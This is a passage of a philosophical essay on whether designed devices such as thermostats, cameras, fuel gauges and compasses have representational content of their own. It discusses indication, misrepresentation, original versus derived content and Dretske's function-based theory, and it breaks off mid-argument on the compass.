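# Whether Thermostats, Cameras and Other Designed Devices Have Representational Content of Their Own

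## What a thermostat and a camera do, and what it would be for them to represent

Representational content is what a state is about, or what it presents as being so. The belief that spring is coming, for example, is about spring, and it is true or false depending on whether spring is coming. Sentences, maps and memories also have content, while pebbles have none. Philosophers disagree about whether thermostats, fuel gauges and cameras do. People talk as if these devices have content ("the thermostat thinks it's warm in here", "the photo shows a horse"), but people also build them for human purposes and read them, so the content may come from people. The dispute is part of a larger effort to explain how any physical thing, including a brain, comes to be about anything else. Simple devices are useful in that effort because their workings are known. An engineer can list every step between the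 cold air and the running furnace, but philosophers still have to decide whether any of those steps represents the cold.

### How the two devices work

In its simplest form, a thermostat is a switch that turns on or off as the temperature changes. Older household thermostats contain a bimetallic strip, which is two ribbons of different metals, often brass and steel, bonded face to face. Most metals grow longer as they warm, but at different rates. UC Santa Barbara's *Bimetallic strip*, a physics demonstration page, gives the rule as ΔL = αL₀ΔT. The gain in length is the original length times the rise in temperature times a constant, α, which is 18 to 19 millionths per degree Celsius for brass and roughly 11 to 12.5 millionths for steel. If a strip ten centimeters long warms by seven degrees, the brass on its own would gain about 13 thousandths of a millimeter and the steel about 8. Because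 the bond stops the metals from sliding along each other, the strip curves, with the brass on the outside of the bend. The curving turns a difference in length too small to see into a usable movement. If the strip is about 0.4 millimeters thick, its free end shifts by nearly a millimeter.

Manufacturers usually wind the strip into a coil. One end sits on the mechanism that the dial adjusts, and it also connects to a power source. The other end hangs close to an electrical contact that leads to the furnace's control board. When the house cools far enough below the setting, the free end touches the contact, current flows and the furnace runs. When the house warms up, the end pulls away and the furnace stops. Many thermostats also have a short wire beneath the coil, the anticipator, which gently heats the strip while the furnace is running. The contact then opens a little before the house reaches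 the setting, which keeps the room from overshooting. So for part of every heating cycle, the strip is warmer than the room by design.

A camera's lens bends light so that rays from one point in the scene meet at one point on a sensor. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The masters of light* (2009) describes one kind of sensor, the charge-coupled device, which is a silicon plate with millions of light-sensitive cells. Light knocks electrons loose in each cell, and the cell holds them. More light frees more electrons. A voltage then moves the electrons off the plate row by row, so that a grid of 10 by 10 cells comes out as a chain of 100 charges, and circuits turn the charges into digits. A rival design, CMOS, reads each cell in place. The plate registers only brightness, so manufacturers add color by putting a red, green or blue filter over each cell. They use twice as many green filters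 as red or blue ones because of the sensitivity of the human eye. The camera stores the result as a list of numbers.

When a camera photographs a horse, the numbers it records depend on the horse. A darker horse would have left fewer electrons in the cells where its image fell. But no step in the process distinguishes horses from other things, and a well-painted plywood horse could have left the same numbers. A basic camera also does nothing with the numbers except store them, while a thermostat's strip controls a furnace.

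### A candle under the thermostat

Suppose the dial is set to 20 °C and the room is at 15 °C, but a candle burning below the thermostat keeps the strip at 22 °C. The contact stays open, so the furnace stays off and the people in the room get colder.

A thermostat's strip can easily be warmer or cooler than the rest of the room. In a classroom demonstration at Montana State University, the instructor holds a thermostat with its strip 15 centimeters above a flame, and the contacts open in a few seconds. With the right setting, breathing on the strip is enough. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory advised householders in a 1997 fact sheet to keep thermostats away from direct sunlight, drafts, doorways and windows, partly to prevent "ghost readings".

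Suppose a candle warms a thermostat to 22 °C in a cold room, and the furnace stays off. The householder will probably say that the thermostat has made a mistake, because it represents the cold room as warm. A physicist could reply that nothing in the device has gone wrong. Its brass and steel strip bends exactly as it should at 22 °C, and the open contact cuts off the current that the furnace needs to run. On this description, the candle has only heated the device, as it would heat butter on the same shelf, and nobody would say that the melted butter misrepresents the room's temperature.

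The householder and the physicist disagree about whether the open contact has content. If it has the content that the room is at 20 °C or above, it misrepresents the room, which is colder. If it has no content, nothing about it can be false, and calling the result a "mistake" means only that nobody wanted it. Philosophers rely heavily on the capacity to misrepresent as a test of whether something represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the common view that this capacity is essential to genuine representation. For example, a state is a belief that today is sunny only if it would be false on a day that wasn't sunny.

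The strip may seem to be about temperature because it reliably depends on temperature. Philosophers call this reliable dependence indication. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, says that one state indicates another when the first occurs only if the second does, and when this is because of a real dependency, so that the first would not have occurred without the second. Smoke indicates fire, and tree rings indicate growth. Indicators are very common, and people ignore most of them.

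But indication cannot be wrong. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, illustrated this with two examples that philosophers still use. Nobody can sensibly say that a patient's spots meant measles but the patient did not have measles. Three rings on a bus's bell, however, mean that the bus is full even when the conductor is mistaken and there are seats left.

On this test the thermostat looks like the spots. The open contact indicates a warm room only if it would not be open in a cold one, and here it is open in a cold one. So it indicates not that the room is warm but that the strip is, or perhaps that either the room is warm or there is a flame nearby. Either way, what it indicates is true. If content is built out of indication alone, every apparent error can be removed like this, by adding the new cause to what the state indicates. This is called the "disjunction problem" because the added causes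 are joined by "or". Photographs have the same problem. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, imagines a red wall in ordinary light and a white wall lit by a hidden red bulb, which would produce the same picture. If a picture's content is whatever causes it, the content is that the wall is either red or white under a red light, and the picture is never wrong about the wall.

Neither of the two fairly obvious repairs makes room for error. The first requires the dependence to hold only under suitable background conditions. In a house where nobody puts anything hot near the thermostat, the open contact does indicate a warm room. In the house with the candle, those conditions fail, so the contact does not indicate a warm room, truly or falsely. Somebody also has to decide which conditions are suitable, and if the device's users decide, the content seems to be theirs. The second repair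 weakens indication, so that a state indicates whatever it makes more likely. An open contact could then indicate a warm room even on an evening when the room is cold. But that would not make the contact false, just as dark clouds, which make rain more likely, are not false when the afternoon stays dry.

The account so far seems to lack a standard that the strip can fall short of, and the usual candidate is a function. A thing's function is what it is for, and a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping sound, but they are for pumping, even when they are too damaged to do it well. If the strip has the function of indicating the temperature of the room, then it fails to perform that function in the candle case, even though no part of it is broken.

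The anticipator helps to show how much function matters. Like the candle, its wire heats the strip above room temperature and opens the contact while the room is still slightly below 20 °C. Yet nobody calls the anticipator's effect a mistake, because it serves the thermostat's purpose, whereas the candle defeats it. It would be hard to distinguish the two cases using a theory based only on the temperatures of the strip and the room.

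But a blocked drain fails at its function without representing anything falsely, so theories that explain content by functions, known together as teleosemantics, have to specify which functions matter. Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function to indicate. Others look to the systems that produce and respond to a signal. David Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* uses the example of monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run into trees at the call for a leopard, look up at the call for an eagle and look down at the call for a snake. The monkey that calls is the producer, the system whose job is to make the signal under certain conditions. The monkey that hears it is the consumer, the system whose job is to respond, and it does that job properly when the signal fits the world. Running up a tree is the right response if a leopard is nearby, and on this view that is why the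 call is about leopards.

In the thermostat, the strip looks like a producer, and the switch and furnace together might be a consumer. In the camera, the sensor produces a pattern, but the only obvious consumer is the person who later looks at the picture. Tree rings are an even weaker case since, as Martínez remarks, onlookers can learn a tree's age from them but nothing in the tree reads them.

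### Three questions in one

To ask whether a thermostat represents is to ask several things at once, and someone can answer them differently.

One question is whether a state has content at all. Nearly everyone agrees about the extremes. Martínez's examples are river pebbles, which clearly have no content, and some of the activity in the brain's visual pathways, which probably has some. Cognitive scientists disagree about cases in between, such as the alarm calls of vervet monkeys and quorum sensing, the chemical signaling by which bacteria respond to their own numbers. The physicist who thinks the candle merely heats the thermostat is denying that the thermostat's state has content, so for that physicist no further questions about its content arise.

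Someone who grants that the open contact has content must still say what that content is. It might be about the temperature of the strip, of the air touching the strip, or of the room, and the candle causes an error only if it is about the room. A closed contact might be a description, an instruction to run the furnace, or both, and theorists of representation allow for all of these.

A photograph's content can mean either what it is a picture of or how it presents that thing, a distinction Dretske (1984) drew in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*. In his example, a black horse is photographed from far away, in bad light and out of focus. The result is a picture of a black horse, although viewers can see only a blurry spot. Resemblance does not determine what a picture is of, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the philosopher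 Dennis Stampe's case of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The picture looks equally like both twins, but it is of Judy, seemingly because she played the right part in producing it, which studying the print would not reveal.

A device's state may have content only because people give it that content. The sign "%", for example, means percent only because people use it that way. Philosophers call such content derived, and call content original when it does not depend on anyone intending or interpreting the state to have it. Someone could agree with the householder that the open contact means the room is at 20 °C or above, and that this is false in the candle case, but still hold that the contact means this only because manufacturers and householders treat it that way. On this view, the thermostat does misrepresent the room, but its content is derived, like that of a misprinted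 timetable.

The answers matter to theories of consciousness because some philosophers explain conscious experience itself as a kind of representation. On such a theory, what an experience is like for someone depends on how it represents things as being. Dretske defended a theory of this sort in his book *Naturalizing the Mind*. According to the abstract of *Dretske on naturalizing the mind*, he holds that how an organism takes things to be, its "subjectivity", depends on what physical state it is in and on what that state has the biological function to indicate. If content of any kind were enough for experience, thermostats and fuel gauges might have experiences too. A theorist who finds that absurd can deny that such devices have content of their own, or can say what else experience requires. Requiring a biological function would exclude the thermostat, but a defender of the theory then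 needs to explain why a function given by a manufacturer would not be enough.

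## Original and derived content, and the argument that artifacts have only the second

The figures "9:15" in a railway timetable stand for a train's departure because the company means them that way and passengers read them that way, not because of anything in the paper and ink. The philosopher John Haugeland held the same view of words. In a 1985 passage quoted in the chapter *Mental Representation and Meaning*, he wrote that the sound "horse" means a certain kind of animal only because English speakers mean that by it. The meaning of words derives from the meaning of thoughts, and thoughts must get their meaning in some other way.

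So words have derived content, while thoughts seem to have original content, which does not depend on anyone's intending, assigning or interpreting it. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, John Searle uses the term "intrinsic intentionality", where "intentionality" means aboutness, and complains that readers keep misunderstanding "intrinsic". Such states need not be mysterious, and one of his examples is a strong desire for a cold beer. Nor does he mean "intrinsic" as opposed to "relational", the sense in which the moon has its mass intrinsically but is a satellite only in relation to the earth. A belief could depend on the believer's biology, upbringing and surroundings and still have original content, provided that it isn't about its object merely because somebody takes it to be.

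### Why some content must be original

Suppose that all content were derived. The timetable would be about the 9:15 train because a clerk intended it to be, but the clerk's intention is also about the train, so it would need to get its content from a further state, and that state from another. The series would either go on forever or return to an earlier state. An endless series gives nothing any content, because each state in it has content only if the next one does. A circle gives nothing any content either, because each state's content would depend on itself. Haugeland's version of the argument is that if thoughts got their meanings in the way words do, the meanings of our thoughts would derive from the meanings of our thoughts.

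The best-known account of how words get their content, which builds on Grice's work, is hard to extend to the brain. On this account, a speaker means something by an utterance because of what she intends to communicate with it, and a word acquires a standing meaning when a community shares a plan, or convention, for using it that way. Brain states could get their content like this only if someone or something used them with the intention of communicating. People don't use their own brain states in this way, and they are unaware of most of them. Parts of the brain could do so only if they had beliefs and intentions themselves, which *Mental Representation and Meaning* dismisses as implausible.

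The regress argument shows that if anything has derived content, something has original content. The argument does not limit original content to minds, because it allows the regress to end at a thermostat, so a philosopher who wants to exclude devices needs a further argument. Ned Block and Ruth Millikan have both defended theories on which mental and nonmental representation are basically the same.

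### Thirsty lawns

Searle adds a category for cases in which people talk as if something had content when it has none. He compares three remarks. In the first, a person who has drunk nothing all day says that he is thirsty. His thirst has original content, since it involves a desire to drink. The second remark is that the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty". The sentence has content only because French speakers use it to express something. In the third, the person says that his lawn is thirsty. This is a figure of speech, because the lawn is short of water but doesn't want any. Searle calls this "as-if" intentionality and stresses that it is not a kind of intentionality.

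Derived content, unlike as-if content, is real. A map of California, for example, can be literally correct or incorrect. Searle says that maps, sentences and pictures of Winston Churchill all have derived content. But when people say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, or that a carburetor knows when to enrich the fuel mixture, he thinks they are ascribing only as-if content, as they do when they call a lawn thirsty. The difference matters when a candle keeps a thermostat's contact open in a cold room. If the open contact has derived content, it misrepresents the room's temperature. If its content is only as-if, it misrepresents nothing, and a householder who says the thermostat made a mistake is speaking figuratively.

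It isn't obvious which of these is right. Searle is discussing the claim that the whole device perceives something, which would be a mental state. The numbers on the dial clearly have derived content, because people read them. The contact seems to fall in between, since few householders have ever seen it, but an engineer put it there to switch the furnace according to the room's temperature.

Searle insists on the as-if category because nearly everything behaves as if it had goals. A dropped stone moves as if it wanted to reach the center of the earth and were following the rule S = ½gt². If such behavior were enough for real goals, everything in the universe would have a mind. This is a good reason not to infer content from regularities in behavior alone. But a thermostat, unlike a stone, has a part whose function is to indicate temperature, so the argument doesn't put the two in the same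 class.

### A thermostat with three beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy credited thermostats with beliefs, partly, he wrote, to provoke people who regarded such talk as sloppy. His thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it as it is. McCarthy allows it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no opinion about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on. It also need not understand the concept "too cold", since the structure of that phrase belongs to the language of the people describing the device.

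McCarthy thinks it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps people to understand, predict or repair the machine. He admits that engineers can understand thermostats without it. But thermostats measure temperature in different ways, and the three beliefs describe something they have in common. Talk of belief can also help to locate a fault. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken, and the plumber found a stuck valve.

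Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, objects that McCarthy is asking people to accept that a "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in exactly the sense that their children do. He says he is rejecting this without argument. In his view, the study of the mind starts from facts, such as the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, and any theory that denies this is false. He also gives some reasons, one of which is that real beliefs can be nervous, dogmatic or superstitious, and a thermostat can't have beliefs of these kinds. Another is that if most machines have beliefs, a theory of the mind can no longer explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. Searle suggests that people talk as if thermostats perceive things because tools are extensions of human purposes.

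McCarthy's draft answer, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), also defends telling a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. McCarthy says this makes proper use of the child's ideas about minds. He denies that all machines, including telephones and light switches, have beliefs. Ascribing beliefs is useful, in his view, only when it is the best way to express what someone knows about a system, which is sometimes true of thermostats. He wants a theory of belief to include thermostats for the same reason that the number system includes 0 and 1, even though nobody would need numbers if every set had at most one member.

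This partly answers the worry that minds would be everywhere. It doesn't show that the thermostat's states have content of their own, because McCarthy's test concerns the best way for people to express what they know, and a description could pass it just by being convenient. But Searle's objection doesn't show that the states lack content, either, because the thermostat could have no beliefs and still have a state that is about the room. Maps, for example, have content even though they cannot be nervous or dogmatic.

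### Two senses of "derived"

Someone who agrees that a device's content is derived may not be committed to much, because philosophers use "derived" in two senses, as Horst (1996) points out in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*. In the causal sense, as Horst defines it, X has a semantic property P derivatively if X has P, some other thing Y has P, and Y's having P is at least part of the cause of X's having P.

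In the other sense, which Horst calls conceptual dependence, to say that a symbol means something is to say something about the people who use it. Horst borrows a comparison from Aristotle. A person is healthy if she is in good health, but a food is healthy if it contributes to the health of people who eat it. Horst adds that someone would be confused to ask why broccoli is healthy while refusing to hear what it does for the body. In the same way, a symbol's meaning might consist entirely in what people intend by it or how they interpret it.

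A printed word has derived content in both senses. The writer's thought about cats helped cause the word "cat" on the page to be about cats, and the word's meaning also consists in how English speakers use it. If they had all used "cat" for dogs, the same ink would have been about dogs. Kenneth Sayre, one of the philosophers Horst discusses, points out that the letters "go" mean the opposite of "stop" in English but name a board game in Japanese.

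Suppose that a father teaches his daughter the word "cat" by pointing at cats. Her thoughts about cats are derived in the causal sense, because his thoughts about cats are part of the reason she has them. But what she thinks about doesn't consist in anything he intends. Even if he had privately meant "dog" as a joke every time he said the word, while still pointing only at cats, she would have learned to think about cats.

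A fuel gauge is harder to classify. In a common design, a float in the tank changes the current in a wire, and the current moves a needle on the dashboard. The "E" on the dial means "empty" by convention, as a printed word would. But the needle's position depends on the fuel level whatever anyone intends. It also depends on the current, and an engineer could have used the same needle in a current meter. If the needle is about fuel only because its maker meant it to be, its content is derived in both senses, like the word's. If it is instead about fuel because of the job it now does, and the maker's intention explains only how it got that job, its content is derived only in the causal sense, like the child's.

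The regress argument works only against content that consists in someone's intending or interpreting, so a chain of causes poses no problem. The daughter's thoughts are about cats even if their causes run back through her father and his parents, and eventually to ancestors that had no thoughts.

Horst also thinks that Searle and Sayre show only that utterances, inscriptions and the symbols in computers get their content from people, when they need to show that every possible symbol must. But he accepts that interpretation is the only known way for symbols to acquire meaning. So someone who believes that states of the brain, or of a thermostat, have content without an interpreter has to explain how. Theories that base content on functions are attempts to explain this.

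### The argument from assigned functions

Those theories can also seem to count against devices. The argument has three premises:

1. A device's state has content only if it has the function of indicating something.
2. Parts of devices have functions only because designers or users gave them those functions.
3. Content that rests on a function someone gave is derived.

It follows that devices have only derived content, if they have any.

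The first premise has to mean that a state has its content because of its function, which is roughly Dretske's view of representation. It isn't enough that the content requires the function, since content doesn't come from everything it requires. A fuel gauge needs a needle, for example, but that doesn't mean its content comes from the needle's manufacturer. The stronger premise explains why a blocked drain and a melting pat of butter misrepresent nothing, since neither has the function of indicating anything.

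The second premise fits common sense. The strip in a thermostat bends in the heat whether or not anyone has a use for it, but it seems to have the job of indicating the room's temperature because engineers wanted a switch that would respond to it. Some philosophers doubt that the engineers' intentions fully explain this function, because manufacturers also keep and copy the designs that work, in a process much like natural selection.

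Horst's distinction matters most for the third premise. If "derived" has its causal sense, the premise is easy to accept, since the designer's thoughts about temperature helped cause the strip to have its job. But then the conclusion doesn't set the thermostat apart from the child, whose thoughts are also causally derived even though she has content of her own. To show that devices lack original content, the argument has to use the stronger sense. The premise then needs support, because the fact that someone gave a thing its function doesn't imply that what the thing is about consists in that person's intentions.

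Dog breeding is a test case for the third premise. Breeders developed pointers to stop and face hidden game birds, so people's purposes partly explain why pointers do this. Few people would conclude that a pointer's perception of a bird is about the bird only because the breeder takes it that way. Defenders of the premise can reply that natural selection had already given dogs the ability to perceive birds, and that breeders merely adjusted it. This is a fair answer for dogs, but it requires them to accept that human purposes can help shape a system without making all of its content derived. They would then have to explain why a thermostat is different. It may be because all its functions come from people, though Daniel Dennett argues that even this would not distinguish it from humans, whose own functions come from natural selection.

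Searle would not accept the conclusion for every artifact. He says a man-made machine could obviously think if it had a nervous system sufficiently like a human one, because duplicating the causes would duplicate the effects. His objection to computers is that running a program is not enough for content, and that any content they seem to have is in the minds of the people who program and use them. So his case against the thermostat depends on what it is made of and what that material can do, and would be the same if nobody had designed it.

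### Content that starts with consciousness

Philosophers who hold the phenomenal intentionality theory also deny that thermostats have original content, but they do so without appealing to functions or designers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* describes the theory as the view that some states with content are constituted by phenomenal states, or states of conscious experience, and that all the others are importantly related to such states. In *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, Kriegel describes the guiding idea that content enters the world with a certain kind of conscious experience and is then "passed around" to things that have no experiences, such as sentences and paintings. Angela Mendelovici and others also defend versions of this idea. On theories that start from indication or function, content is similarly passed on, but it enters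 the world with a natural relation between a creature's inner states and its surroundings.

Kriegel reviews several arguments for starting with experience. Charles Siewert argues that if someone has an experience as of something square and nothing nearby is square, the experience is inaccurate without anyone having to interpret it. Another argument involves a brain in a vat that is physically identical to the reader's own brain throughout its existence and receives identical inputs. Intuitively, its conscious life would have the same content as the reader's, although its connections to the world would be quite different. Both arguments suggest that experience is enough for some content. They don't establish that experience is the only original source of content, which is the stronger claim needed to exclude the thermostat.

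If the stronger claim is true, a thermostat that has no experiences has no original content, and neither would an identical one that a storm had somehow assembled in a junkyard. A conscious robot could have original content on this theory even though engineers had chosen every part of it, but a bacterium without experiences could not, even though nobody designed it.

The main objection is that a great deal of content seems to be unconscious. A woman in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France. When she is awake, the early stages of her visual system seem to represent edges, but she is never aware of those stages. Brandl notes in *Intentionality, Information, and Experience* that supporters of information-based theories count it as an advantage that these theories can attribute content to unconscious states, and perhaps even to robots. If unconscious states can have content without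 depending on conscious ones, the thermostat's lack of experience doesn't settle whether it has content of its own.

Defenders reply that unconscious states do depend on conscious ones for their content. *Intentional Inexistence and Phenomenal Intentionality* (Kriegel 2007) proposes that all representation derives from conscious representation. Searle makes a related claim, which Kriegel quotes elsewhere, that every unconscious state with content is at least potentially conscious. This fits the sleeping woman, who would consciously think that Paris is in France if someone woke her and asked. (Her belief would then be "derived" only in a wider sense than usual, because nobody has to interpret it.) It fits early vision much less well, because she cannot bring those stages to consciousness. A defender can say that their content is only as-if, or that it depends on the scientists who describe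 them. But defenders would then have to treat much of the science of vision as a useful figure of speech, which is a large concession to make for a conclusion about thermostats.

Siewert's argument requires experience to be free of interpretation, but Horowitz argues that people interpret their own experiences too, and fail to notice because they do it from the inside. If so, an experience does not determine what it represents much more deeply than a word does. Horowitz still allows that mental states could have original content, in the sense that their content has priority over that of language.

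Brandl concludes that neither side has refuted the other, because each relies on premises that the other rejects. Jonathan Lowe, for instance, argues that machines without conscious experience cannot have genuine thoughts, but he assumes that thought must start from how things appear to a subject, which information-based theorists dispute. People who think that content comes from functions therefore have little reason to deny that a thermostat has content of its own just because it is unconscious. The argument from assigned functions is harder for them to ignore, because they already accept its first premise.

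## Dretske on gauges, thermostats and the function of indicating

Fred Dretske accepted that a state has its content because of its function and that people give instruments their functions. He still thought that gauges and thermostats literally represent things. In his view, they differ from animals in where their functions come from and in what their content can explain. He developed this view in a 1984 paper and two books, *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), often using devices from cars and houses as examples.

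### Three questions about a control system

In the 1984 paper, Dretske defines a representational system as any system whose function is to indicate, by its various states, how things stand with some other object, condition or magnitude. He admits that this doesn't require much. A car's tachometer qualifies, because the positions of its needle indicate how fast the engine is turning. A doorbell has only two states, ringing and silent, but they indicate whether someone is pressing the button, so it represents the button's position. (The ringing also indicates that someone is at the door. Dretske doesn't explain why the doorbell represents the button and not the visitor, and this kind of choice later causes trouble for his theory.)

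A tachometer only displays something, while a thermostat also controls something. Dretske thinks an animal's cognitive system is a control mechanism too, one that uses information to start, adjust and stop behavior. He asks what any such mechanism represents, how it represents it, and which parts of the representation, if any, control what the mechanism does.

A thermostat represents the temperature of the room as above or below the setting. Dretske says that if it had no way of doing this, nobody could explain how it controls the furnace. He compares it to a wolf that chases one sick caribou and ignores thousands of healthy ones. The chase would be just as impossible to explain if nothing in the wolf represented that caribou as defenseless.

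To show why control raises a separate question, Dretske imagines covering a hole in a wall with a photograph of a black horse. The photograph's content has nothing to do with how well it hides the hole, and a picture of a white cow would work equally well. A representation in a control system has to affect behavior through the same properties that give it its content. The thermostat seems to meet this condition, since the strip's curvature both indicates the temperature and closes the contact. But in *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske decided that content could play a larger role in an animal than it does in a thermostat.

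### Who supplies the function

*Explaining Behavior* sorts representational systems into three types. Scaruffi, in *The Nature of Consciousness*, summarizes them as symbols, which have no power of their own to represent; signs such as gauges, which are causally related to what they indicate; and natural systems, whose functions do not come from people. If someone describing a traffic accident puts a salt shaker on the table to stand for a bus, the shaker is a symbol. Its position depends on where the bus was only through what the speaker remembers and decides to show.

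The thermostat belongs with the gauges. People gave its strip the job of indicating temperature, but their decision didn't make it vary with temperature. They couldn't have given it the job of indicating the price of wheat, because it doesn't vary with that price. They could choose only among the things it could already indicate. McIntyre (1999), in *Naturalizing Phenomenology?*, gives the example of a thermometer that stays below 0 °C for weeks. This may indicate that sweater sales will rise, but the thermometer doesn't represent sweater sales, because nobody designed it to indicate them.

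In *Naturalizing the Mind*, Dretske keeps essentially the same definition and applies it to properties such as speed. If a speedometer's needle points to 50 when the car is going 60 kilometers per hour, the speedometer misrepresents the speed, because its design and calibration make that position stand for 50. Which car it represents depends instead on which car it is attached to. According to Dretske, a speedometer on a workbench still represents speed, but not the speed of any particular car.

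Dretske calls instruments such as gauges and thermostats conventional representations, because people's purposes give them their functions. A natural representation gets its function from evolution or learning. According to McIntyre's summary, evolution gives a system the function of indicating a property only if indicating it is useful to the system, the information is available to guide the system's further responses, and evolution selected the system for indicating that property. Dretske holds that conscious experiences are natural representations that meet some further conditions, so on his view instruments don't have experiences, however accurate they are.

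One of Dretske's examples is a parasite that attaches itself to a host only when the host's surface is almost exactly 18 °C. An engineer could build a switch that closes at the same temperature. Dretske says the parasite's experience represents the host as being at 18 °C, and that anyone who knows what it is to be at 18 °C knows all there is to know about the quality of that experience. The switch also represents a temperature, but it has no experience, because its function came from an engineer.

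This way of excluding instruments depends on history. Dretske says that two physically indistinguishable pieces of gray matter could differ in whether they have thoughts and experiences because of their different pasts. McIntyre finds this hard to reconcile with what experience is like. He points out that the same water can feel cool to one hand and warm to the other, so the feeling can't simply be the temperature that the experience represents. The appeal to history also has an odd consequence for people. Seager (1997), in *Fred Dretske, Naturalizing the Mind*, remarks that if he himself turned out to be an artifact, whether he had working representations would presumably depend on his creators' intentions.

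Michael Tye defended a similar theory of experience in *Ten Problems of Consciousness* (1995), but with a different account of content. Roughly, he held that a state represents a condition if, under optimal circumstances, the state would occur when and only when the condition held, and because it held. A simple device can meet this standard. If optimal circumstances for a thermostat exclude nearby flames, its open contact represents the room as warm, and does so falsely when a candle has heated the strip in a cold room. Because thermostats can have this kind of content, Tye needs another way to exclude them from his theory of experience. He requires that the content be "poised", meaning ready to make a direct difference to beliefs and desires, and a thermostat presumably has neither. A robot with beliefs and desires could pass Tye's test regardless of who built it, whereas Dretske would also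 have to ask how its parts got their functions. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism* (2023), Tye describes his later move to panpsychism, the view that consciousness in some form is a basic feature of matter.

### Why the furnace and not the garage door

Dretske's main reason for ranking thermostats below rats concerns explanation. The thermostat's strip touches the contact as it cools because of its shape, and an engineer can explain this without mentioning what the strip represents. Dretske raises the same worry about beliefs by comparing them to coins in a vending machine. The machine responds to a coin's size and shape, so the coin's value doesn't affect what the machine does. If brain cells respond only to the physical properties of other brain cells, the content of a belief seems equally irrelevant to what a person does.

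Dretske begins his answer by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the distinction with a friend's house where the garage door opens as the day gets warmer. The triggering cause is the rise in temperature, which bent the strip in a thermostat and closed a circuit to the door's motor. A visitor who knew all this could still wonder why anyone had connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps it was done to cool the house, to let the dog out, or as a joke. The structuring cause is whatever caused the system to be set up so that a warm strip opens the door.

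Dretske thinks of behavior as a process in which an internal state causes a movement. If someone pushes Bonnie's arm, her arm moves, but that isn't something she does. He thinks that explaining why she moved her arm usually means giving a structuring cause, which explains why a certain state in her causes that movement and not another. Content might therefore help explain behavior, since what a state indicates might help explain how the state came to have its effects, even if it plays no part in triggering them.

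What a thermostat's bimetallic strip indicates helps explain why it controls the furnace, but only through the engineer's beliefs and goals. She connected the strip to the furnace because she knew that it indicates temperature and wanted a furnace that would respond to temperature. If she had wrongly believed that a plain brass strip would bend in the same way, she would have connected that instead. If nobody had known what bimetallic strips do, the strip might never have been connected. The explanation therefore relies on the content of her beliefs, which is the sort of thing Dretske is trying to account for.

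Dretske thinks a trained rat is different from a gauge or thermostat. The rat is in a box where pressing a lever produces food, but only when a light is on. At first, some state in its brain indicates that the light is on but does not make it press the lever. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food appears. As this is repeated, the state gradually comes to cause pressing, which it would not have done if the food had not depended on the light. So the fact that the state indicates that the light is on helps explain why it now controls the rat's behavior, and nobody had to notice that fact for this to happen. Dretske holds that the state thereby acquires the function of indicating that the light is on, and becomes a belief or at least a simple forerunner of one.

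The experimenter who set up the box decided only when food would appear. She did not connect anything inside the rat, and she did not need to know which of its brain states indicated the light. A tree that dropped fruit only on sunny days could train a wild rat in much the same way.

Lockery and Stich compared this story with what neuroscientists knew in 1989. Nervous systems do contain states that vary reliably with particular stimuli, and artificially stimulating parts of the brain and spinal cord can produce twitches, scratches and blinks. Neuroscientists knew much less about how rewards for an animal's own actions connect such states to movements. They knew more about classical conditioning, which Pavlov studied and in which food follows a signal whatever the animal does. Lockery and Stich concluded that Dretske's account fits the known mechanisms of conditioning well but is a poor model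 of human thought.

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, argues that the account fails even for simple learning. On Dretske's theory, the rat's state has the function of indicating the light only once it has come to cause pressing, so that function can't explain why it causes pressing. The state causes pressing because it indicated the light earlier, during training, and indication is not yet content. A defender could say that mentioning the content is a way of referring to this earlier fact, but Ludwig replies that people could then mention the earlier fact and leave the content out.

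This seems right, and it means that content in Dretske's sense does not itself do the structuring in either the rat or the thermostat. But what the rat's state indicated explains that state's present role whatever anyone believed about it, while what the strip indicates explains the thermostat's wiring only because an engineer knew about it.

Ludwig also objects that most beliefs have no fixed effect. Someone who believes he has been insulted may do nothing, return the insult or plot revenge, depending on what else he believes and wants. If a belief got its content by coming to cause one type of movement, that content could not explain all the others. This is a serious problem for a theory of human belief, but less so for a theory of simple control systems, where a state may have only one effect.

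### The compass

The strip's dependence on temperature doesn't come from people, and Dretske came to regard this kind of dependence as a simple form of aboutness in its own right. *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works* (Dretske 2000, first published in 1994) defends the principle in its title and applies it to minds. Dretske doesn't think that being able to build something is enough to understand it. His son once assembled a television from a kit and still had no idea how television worked, because he didn't understand the parts. A good recipe for a mind also can't include thoughts among its ingredients, but it can include a compass, which Dretske argues already has some original intentionality.

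His argument relies on a feature of sentences about belief. Jay may believe that Peter Parker is a college student without believing that Spiderman is, although they are the same person. Replacing one name with the other can turn a true sentence into a false one. Philosophers call a context like this "intensional", with an "s". Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Dretske's Compass* sets out the argument in two premises:

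1. If ascribing a property to something creates an intensional context, that thing has original intentionality.
2. Saying that a compass indicates magnetic north creates an intensional context.

It follows that a compass has original intentionality.

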